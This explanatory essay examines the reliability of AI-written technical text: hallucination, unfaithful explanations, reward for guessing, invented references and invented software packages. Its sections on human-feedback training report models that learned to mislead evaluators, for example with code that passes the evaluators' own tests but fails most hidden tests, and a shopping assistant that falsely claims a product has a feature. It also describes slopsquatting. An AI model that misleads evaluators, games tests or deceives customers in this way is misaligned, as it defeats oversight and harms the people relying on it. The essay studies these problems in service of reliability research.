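# Whether AI-generated technical writing can be trusted

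## What a reader needs in order to trust a technical explanation

A language model is a program that engineers first train to predict text, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, liken the prediction stage to a fill-the-blank game that the program plays over and over. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to write software documentation, answers on programming forums, summaries of research, whole papers and mathematical proofs. Much of this text is correct, but the wrong passages tend to read as smoothly as the right ones because the same process produces both.

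Whether readers can trust AI-generated technical writing depends partly on the AI, but the problem is also an old one, because outsiders to a subject have always found technical prose hard to judge.

### Truth, reasons and wording

A sound technical explanation makes true claims, gives reasons that support them, and puts both in words its reader can follow. An explanation can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

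A technical explanation can be clearly worded and logical but still false. For example, someone might read that "a Python list is a chain in which each item points to the next, so reaching the millionth item means stepping through all the items before it." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false because the standard version of the programming language Python stores a list as an array, a block of memory in which the computer can work out where any item is and go straight to it. When a language model presents a false or invented statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, adds that such statements look plausible and can occur without anyone intending to deceive. Some hallucinations involve much more than a wrong detail. When the data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon",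 a phenomenon she had made up, it gave an account with citations that was so convincing that she checked whether the phenomenon existed.

An explanation can give a bad reason for a true conclusion. An example is "There are infinitely many prime numbers, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and the primes are among them." The sentence is easy to read and its conclusion is true, as Euclid proved, but the reason doesn't support it. The same reasoning would show that there are infinitely many even primes, and there is exactly one. This is hand-waving, which means replacing the step an argument depends on with a phrase that sounds like a reason. It is easy to miss because a reader who looks up the conclusion will find it confirmed.

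Most people cannot use the reason given in this true statement: "The square root of 2 is irrational, because the 2-adic valuation of a nonzero rational square is even." A number theorist needs nothing more, but for most other readers "2-adic valuation" is jargon, meaning specialist or newly coined wording that the intended reader does not know and the text does not define. The term means the number of times 2 divides a number, with any 2s in the bottom of a fraction counted as negative. With that definition, more readers can follow the proof. Squaring a nonzero fraction doubles the count, so the count for a square is always even. The count for the number 2 is one, which is odd, so no fraction squared gives 2.

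### Plausibility, faithfulness and calibration

Researchers who study how AI systems explain their own answers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is right. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against confusing the two. Their example was a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to generate an explanation for each decision. Training favours text that people find convincing, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the system decided.

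A model's explanation of its own answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to the workings behind either. Suppose a model has met a textbook problem so often in training that it reproduces the answer from memory, then writes out a derivation. The derivation may be correct, and a student can still learn the mathematics from it. But it is a weaker reason for an engineer to trust the model's next answer, because the model did not use it to reach the first. A model can also give a wrong answer and a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

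For most technical writing, then, correctness matters more than faithfulness. Faithfulness becomes important when the reader's confidence depends on something the model reports having done, such as running the tests or checking every case. It is also hard to measure, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how they use indirect tests instead, whose results can vary between tasks or models.

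Calibration is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about ninety of the hundred days when they give a 90% chance of rain. Technical prose rarely includes percentages, so readers judge the writer's confidence from wording such as "is" or "may be". If a model writes "is" both when it is sure and when it is unsure, readers can't tell from the wording how confident it is in each claim.

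### Why readers go by style

Checking an explanation takes time and usually requires the knowledge the reader came for. Anyone who programs can easily test the Python sentence. Checking a proof requires the training to follow it, and checking a research paper may require days and a laboratory. Snoswell and Burgess concluded that a summary only an expert can check is useless as an explanation, though they allowed that people already competent in a field might use such a model as a kind of autocomplete. Their conclusion seems right for readers who want to learn something. An expert is in a better position, since spotting a mistake is often quicker than writing the page.

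Readers who cannot check an explanation judge it by how it sounds. Shao cites work showing that people base their trust in AI systems on fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook accuracy when nobody corrects the errors. Shao is more tentative about whether these qualities make hallucinations especially persuasive, and calls for experiments to test this.

Style used to be reasonable evidence that a technical explanation was right. Until recently, writing an orderly page with the right terminology and apt references required spending time with the subject, and people who have done that are right more often than people who have not. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) describes what has changed. It lists superficial competence (the text displays a skill that once required real expertise but has little substance) and asymmetric effort (a short prompt replaces the work) among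 the typical features of "slop", a common name for low-grade AI-generated content. When polish takes almost no effort, it is much weaker evidence that a knowledgeable person was responsible for the text.

The person who posts AI-generated text may be no better able to judge it than the reader. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of software developers' discussions, reports that people who submit such material often lack the understanding to evaluate it. One developer described an AI agent that invented external services and then wrote stand-ins for them, so the code was internally consistent but connected to nothing real. A study of complaints cannot show how common this is, but the example shows why internal consistency, one of the things a careful non-expert would look for, is not enough to establish that code works.

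### Four precedents

In its Spring/Summer 1996 issue, the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article on quantum gravity by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. Sokal had deliberately filled it with nonsense to see whether the journal would print something that sounded good and flattered its editors' views. He reported in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that the editors had consulted nobody who knew the physics. Every work he cited was real and every quotation accurate, so a reader who checked the references would have found nothing wrong. But he moved from some philosophical remarks by Heisenberg and Bohr to the claim that quantum physics agrees with postmodern theory, and then to the abolition of objective reality, without arguing for either step. He covered the gaps with talk of "nonlinearity" and "flux".

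Sokal confessed that May in the magazine *Lingua Franca*, and the magazine's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) records the quarrel over academic jargon that followed. The hoax is weaker evidence that style fools readers than its fame suggests. Sokal admitted that it was one article at one journal, without controls, and he thought the editors liked it because they liked its conclusion.

Nine years later, three MIT students wrote a program that assembles random computer science papers from a hand-written grammar, complete with graphs and citations. MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* still offers it to visitors. The papers use real technical terms, such as "Byzantine fault tolerance", a property of computer networks, but the program only uses them to fill slots in its sentences. *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, from MIT News, reports that a conference accepted one of the papers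 in 2005 without reviewing it and rejected another. More troubling, the publishers IEEE and Springer had over 120 SCIgen papers on their sites, which they removed in 2013 after a French researcher identified them. Anyone in the field who had read a page of one would have known it was nonsense.

Language models made bad text much harder to spot. In November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a model for science whose training data included 48 million papers, and advertised that it could summarise the literature and solve mathematical problems. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* reports that Meta took the demonstration down after three days, on 17 November, because of an outcry over plausible falsehoods. When Snoswell and Burgess asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields, its answers used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for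 instance by mixing up two related algorithms. They partly blamed the training text, since published science leans towards certainty and positive results, and Galactica's wrong answers sounded just as certain. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, later told VentureBeat that the model hallucinated less than others of its day, and that the public had expected a finished product. If Pineau was right about the error rate, Galactica's scientific style probably did as much damage as the number of mistakes.

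OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, the moderators of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, they did so because the answers were too often wrong, looked as if they might be right, and were very easy to produce. Programmers had posted wrong answers before ChatGPT, but each had taken at least a few minutes to write. Now people were posting answers by the thousand, many without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to find the error, and the site's volunteers could not keep up.

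### Three separate questions

Models have since improved enormously but unevenly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that the company had formulated it fully in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. That same month Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at or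 near the top of its science tests, but found that it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Readers can therefore judge whether AI-generated technical text is reliable only if they know what kind of claim it makes and how someone checked it.

It helps to ask separately who or what wrote a text, whether it is correct, and whether its reader can tell. The Stack Overflow ban shows how easily people confuse these questions. The moderators gave correctness and the work of checking as their reasons, but they banned posts based on authorship and allowed sanctions even for a post that would otherwise have been acceptable. That was a defensible way to limit the demands on volunteers' time, but it could not establish that any particular answer was wrong.

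A human wrote Sokal's article and referenced it scrupulously, but it was nonsense. Sokal meant any physics undergraduate to see that, but the editors did not. The Riemann proof is correct, but at 17 million lines of Lean, it is too long to check by reading. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported five days after the announcement that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for humans. Mathematicians can trust the theorem because software checked the steps, but for now there is very little to help a student understand why it holds.

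Whether readers can spot a bad explanation also depends on their expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis whose technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning or the invented finding. They complain that studies of plausibility often ignore this difference. An average rating from a mixed group of readers could therefore make an explanation look persuasive even though the only people able to judge it had rejected it.

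## Why language models write confident text they cannot support

Some confident errors come from what a model learns from text, and others from how developers test and reward it afterwards. The earliest cause would produce errors even if every sentence in the training data were true.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each got the title of his doctoral dissertation wrong.

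A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to a new word, but nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so the model can get it right reliably only if the date was in its training text. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in that text are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item drawn will be entirely new, which is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find more new species. By this estimate, in about a fifth of the places where a text would state a birthday, the date was not in the training text. The model has still learned that a date belongs there, so it writes one. Because only one of 365 possible dates is right, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least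 about 20% of birthdays wrong.

They derive this from a more general result, which compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To use the model as a judge, count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

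error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off.

To prove this, suppose the model accepts some share of the errors as valid. Each of those errors has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least that share of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects some share of the true statements. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does, so an equal share of its output falls there. True statements below the cut-off make up at most V/E of the model's total output, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors. The two shares add up to twice the judging error, because errors and true statements each made up half the test.

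Training on text prediction tends to make δ small. This training penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model had put too little or too much total weight on the statements above the cut-off, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after text-prediction training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

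A well-calibrated model can still produce overconfident text. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can correctly spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates and still print just one of them. The reader sees that date stated as flatly as Einstein's birthday, which models almost never get wrong.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", probably in part because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Better models can remove errors like that one, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday from a text that does not contain it. Models also repeat mistakes in their training data, so real error rates should be higher than the theory's minimum.

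The theory defines truth more narrowly than its conclusions suggest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, on which the newer work builds, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Under that standard, a correct new theorem would be a hallucination, but repeating a mistake from Wikipedia would not. The 2025 version defines errors as falsehoods but assumes that the training text has none. The argument therefore applies much better to isolated details in technical writing, such as citations, version numbers and the names of obscure settings, than to reasoning.

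### Tests that reward guessing

A model could still learn to decline to answer after the prediction stage. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They say models still guess because of the tests that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

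Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and answering pays only when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, and removing it leaves p > t. An examiner who wants answers only above 50% confidence should therefore take off 1 point for an error. For 75% the cost is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and for 90% it is 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0.

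Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state t in the question, as some human exams do, because otherwise the question doesn't indicate how cautious a model should be. They also want the main benchmarks to use the rule. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if guessing still led to higher scores on all the others. Giving models a search engine reduces errors, but benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

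The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain that benchmark marking is the main reason models still guess, because the paper argues from incentives and does not compare models trained under different marking schemes.

### How often current models guess

Leading models hallucinate at different rates, which we would not expect if hallucination were unavoidable. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in economically important areas, drawn from academic and industry sources. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to measure a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it does not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate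 model on the test, the lowest rate the firm listed was 17%.

A guess rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Readers mostly need to know what share of the answers they receive are wrong, and that depends on accuracy too. Call the share of all questions that the model answers correctly a, and the guess rate h. Out of all questions, a share (1 − a)h gets a wrong answer, and the model answers a + (1 − a)h in total. The wrong share of the answers given is therefore

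(1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h)

Take a = 0.6 as an illustration, slightly above the 57% that GPT-5.5 scored. Of 100 questions, the model gets 60 right. With a guess rate of 59% it gives wrong answers to 23.6 of the other 40, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. With a guess rate of 4% it gives only 1.6 wrong answers, or 2.6%. The same formula shows how much the difficulty of the questions matters:

| Questions answered correctly | Wrong share of answers at a 59% guess rate | Wrong share of answers at a 4% guess rate |
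|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.4% |

These figures may explain why the same model can seem dependable to someone asking about familiar material but hopeless to a specialist asking about obscure material. They are not estimates for Astra and Argon, whose accuracies differ, and a model's guess rate probably changes with the subject.

A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of 0% but would be useless. The benchmark's overall index therefore rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero, so the index works like Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. A model that maximised the index would still answer when it was only 51% confident, which is far too low for a drug dose or a command that deletes files.

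### Training on human approval

After the prediction stage, developers commonly train a model on human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method made chatbots much more helpful, but people can only reward what looks right to them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of RLHF on two tasks where a wrong answer can look right. In one, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten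 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's ratings of similar arguments and the other from the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved in any of them.

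| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates the change in how convincing the errors were. Before training, the reading model's arguments often began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which led an evaluator to accept it.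 The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

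This is now a historical result about small models, with seven billion parameters each, and hurried judges. The programming half relied on ten students, and its result was barely statistically significant. Developers have since added a great deal of training on answers that a program can check. But the mechanism does not depend on a model being weak. When a model is rewarded for approval by someone who cannot check its answer, a convincing error is rewarded as much as a correct answer.

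### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that aims at an effect without regard for truth. A liar cares about the truth, because a lie has to depart from it, but a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt explains that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter hides what he is up to. For example, a student who pads an essay with half-understood terms to get a grade may well write some true sentences.

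Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into something they could count. They looked for four habits, all of which turn up in technical writing:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent wording with no content, as in "a robust and elegant solution for modern workloads".
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a commitment, as in "studies suggest this may improve performance in some cases".
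- Paltering is misleading someone with a true statement. "The library passes all its tests" is paltering if it has only three tests.
- Unverified claims are assertions without evidence, such as "this halves memory use" when nobody has measured it.

Their main experiment had a model act as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this unspecified. They then compared Llama-3-8b before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the feature was unspecified, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training. When the assistant was told that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The share of replies that earned the top satisfaction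 rating also rose, to over 80%.

After training, the model still seemed to have most of the information about the products, but that information had less influence on the model's claims to the customer. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave each option as its internal belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", defined as 1 minus the absolute correlation between those beliefs and the model's explicit claims. The index is 1 when the claims have no connection with the beliefs, and 0 when they follow the beliefs perfectly or, as with a consistent liar, reverse them perfectly. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

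Paltering harmed customers' decisions the most. Before training, it did about as much harm as unverified claims, and afterwards its estimated harm nearly doubled. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect on customers' decisions.

All four habits became more common in the shopping tests, by between 27 and 58 percentage points. They increased by only 8 to 10 points on a broader set of advice tasks, which are a better guide to ordinary use. The counts are unreliable because an AI judge did the labelling, and when human raters tried it, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The product-feature result is more reliable because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

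In 2024, before this experiment, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination", which suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their distinction between soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and his colleagues hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions.

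One objection is that this account makes everything a model writes bullshit, including what is true and useful. Wyatt, drawing on David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, contrasts a list of five articles that ChatGPT made up with a referee's report in which Claude found real flaws in a draft paper. Only the list seems to be bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan add that developers train models to be correct, with some success, and that comparing a program to a careless person assumes the program could have cared. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) makes a similar point with a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. Routledge also argues that a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense needs an ulterior motive, and that chatbots have none.

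Wyatt prefers to judge the output. On this view, an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it advances none of the inquiry's aims. This definition avoids guessing at a program's state of mind, and it doesn't count a useful report as bullshit. It may be too broad, though, because an honest slip in a careful proof may advance nothing either, and few people would call that bullshit.

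Liang and colleagues' measurements suggest that indifference to truth, which both sides have treated as fixed, varies in degree with what developers reward, at least in the sense of a weak link between a model's information and its claims. The model's claims matched its information moderately well before the extra training and much less well afterwards. The motive that Routledge finds missing in the chatbot may lie in the reward, which in the shopping experiment was customer satisfaction.

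### Explanations written after the answer

When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, that answer is already part of the text the model has to continue. In most of its training text, what follows "because" supports what came before. Training on human feedback adds a preference for coherent and agreeable replies. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly link the plausibility of such explanations to this tendency to agree with the user. These influences make an explanation plausible whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

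A model might label a film review as positive and cite the word "delightful" as its reason. If a researcher deletes every word that expresses a feeling and asks again, the model sometimes gives the same label, so its answer did not depend on the cited word. Herrewijnen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful, but they warn against relying on such tests because deleting words leaves unnatural text, to which a model may react in unexpected ways. Removing a single comma can change an answer. The same question can also produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Asking for an explanation can itself affect how accurate the answer is, which makes answers and explanations hard to study separately.

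Writing out steps before answering can help a model, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 counted letters, but it does not guarantee an honest answer. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reason before giving advice, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percentage points and paltering (misleading people with selectively true statements) rose by 11.5.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people making a decision should treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate instead of a report on how it reached its answer. If an engineer asks why a model set a server's timeout to 30 seconds, the explanation may be that most requests finish within ten. That may have had nothing to do with the model's choice, but the engineer can check in the server's logs whether it is true.

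## The kinds of error found in machine-written technical text

Anyone can catch an invented reference with one search, but noticing that a symbol changes meaning halfway through a proof requires reading slowly and being able to follow the proof. Most other errors fall between these two in how much the reader has to know to catch them. Which errors are easier to catch also depends on the reader. A programmer who runs the code will probably notice an invented function at once, but may never open the research papers behind the documentation.

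### Invented references

Chatbots can invent references. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, knew this and checked his references after using a chatbot to polish a journal commentary, but the editor still queried one that turned out not to exist. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that this made him wonder how many others had reached print. His team screened 125 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free library of biomedical research, and reported the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Invented references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. In one surgical paper from 2025, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. Review articles, which inform treatment guidelines, had more invented references than other papers (16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6).

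Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They counted a title as unmatched if they could not find it in the main scholarly databases or on Google Scholar. A small share of genuine titles always goes unmatched because of garbled formatting or gaps in the databases. The unmatched share held steady until late 2022 and then climbed, and they count only the excess over the old level as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

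The two estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of more than twenty. Papers there cite about 51 works each, so Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% of references amounts to roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with Topaz's much lower figure for a slightly later date. Topaz says avoiding false alarms was the hardest part of the project, so his system may have missed many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues do not determine whether any particular reference is fake, so anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their total. Both teams found a steep rise, but the rate of fabrication remains very uncertain.

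Most of the affected papers in Zhao and colleagues' data have a few invented references scattered among many real ones, so a reader who looks up three references and finds them all may still miss an invented one. Screening removes few of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version.

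AI researchers also publish papers with false references, although they should be the first to expect them. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, who work for GPTZero, used the company's own checking tool to scan papers from one of the largest AI conferences. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a free checker and ran it on papers from four conferences, counting only references to works that do not exist or references with substantially wrong author lists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined papers from three language-processing conferences, including ACL, whose organisers later found more cases during their final checks for 2026.

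| Who checked | Which papers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100 confirmed inventions in just over 50 papers |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Submissions to ICLR 2026 | 50 inventions |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers accepted by NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 | Two or more likely inventions in about 1 paper in 20 |
| Sakai and colleagues | All ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers from 2024 and 2025 | At least one invention in nearly 300 papers, half of them from EMNLP 2025 |
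| ACL | Papers accepted by ACL 2026 | Inventions in over 100 papers |

GPTZero counted invented references in about 1% of NeurIPS papers. Russinovich and colleagues found them in about 5%, even though they counted a paper only if it had two bad references. GPTZero says it found hundreds of invented references but listed only the 100 it had confirmed, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues call their cases "likely". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that reviewers had given some ICLR submissions with invented references 8 out of 10.

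Some of the fake citations were absurd. One NeurIPS paper credited a real article to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited an author called "Firstname Lastname". Others combined details from real papers, such as one that joined the title of a paper on predicting clicks to the authors, year and conference of another. A search for either part would have found a real paper. Readers therefore need to check that the title, authors and place of publication belong together, which takes patience but no knowledge of the field.

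Invented references can credit real researchers, so a familiar name doesn't show that a reference is genuine. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the real researchers credited in invented references had published 68.8% more than those in comparable genuine citations. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the scholar Sarah Richardson learned from the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* that she had been credited in a made-up citation involving her work.

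Newer models invent references much less often. In 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely invented references, but note that some other models still do. Published papers lag behind the models because biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, according to Topaz. The rate of fake references in new papers may therefore fall soon if authors use the better models.

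Comparing several models also helps. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models gave the same reference. This makes sense if each model fills gaps in its knowledge differently, but models sometimes invent the same thing, as they do with software packages.

### Real references that do not support the claim

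Readers who follow a reference and find a real paper often check no further, so they can miss that the reference is invented. One invented reference in the NeurIPS papers, to a study of "continuous control", had an identifier that opened a real paper with a different title and authors.

A harder case is a correct reference to a paper that does not support the claim it is cited for. For example, a page of documentation might state that "caching halves response times" and link to a careful benchmark that measured memory use. To catch this, a reader has to open the benchmark, find the relevant measurement and know that memory use is different from response time. That is easy enough here, but in a specialist subject the reader may have to study a long paper closely to check one sentence about it.

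*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports on citation errors by models that answer questions from search results. With the search results held fixed, 1.0% of the graded answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.8% of those from GLM-5.3-Flash contained unfaithful citations. The researchers warn that a few grading mistakes could shift these low rates a lot. Luna is also the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Ordinary prose could well be worse, though, because most prompts required the answer in a fixed format, which in a separate check reduced Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

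Even a low error rate adds up in a long document. If each of the 50 citations in a literature review had a 1% chance of misrepresenting its source, independently of the others, about 40% of such reviews would contain at least one misrepresentation. This is only an illustration, because the 1% rate is for whole answers to single questions rather than individual citations.

### Invented functions and packages

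Programmers install packages, or bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models asked for code often name packages to install, and some of these do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026, and later checked the package names in their answers against the live registries.

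| Model | Invented names, as a share of all package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. As with guess rates, a model can look safer because it answers fewer questions. All the models did better on real questions from Stack Overflow than on questions written by a language model.

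The study repeats one from 2024, in which commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models invented 21.7%. Open models have improved a great deal since then, judging by DeepSeek, but commercial models have barely improved. Stronger models have been released since April. Queen and Zou, whose tests run to September 2026, describe invented package names as a problem that has lessened but not disappeared.

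Usually an invented package does no harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for another. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can upload malicious code under one of them, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single upload could reach customers of four different AI companies. This overlap also means that a programmer who gets the same package name from three models should still look it up.

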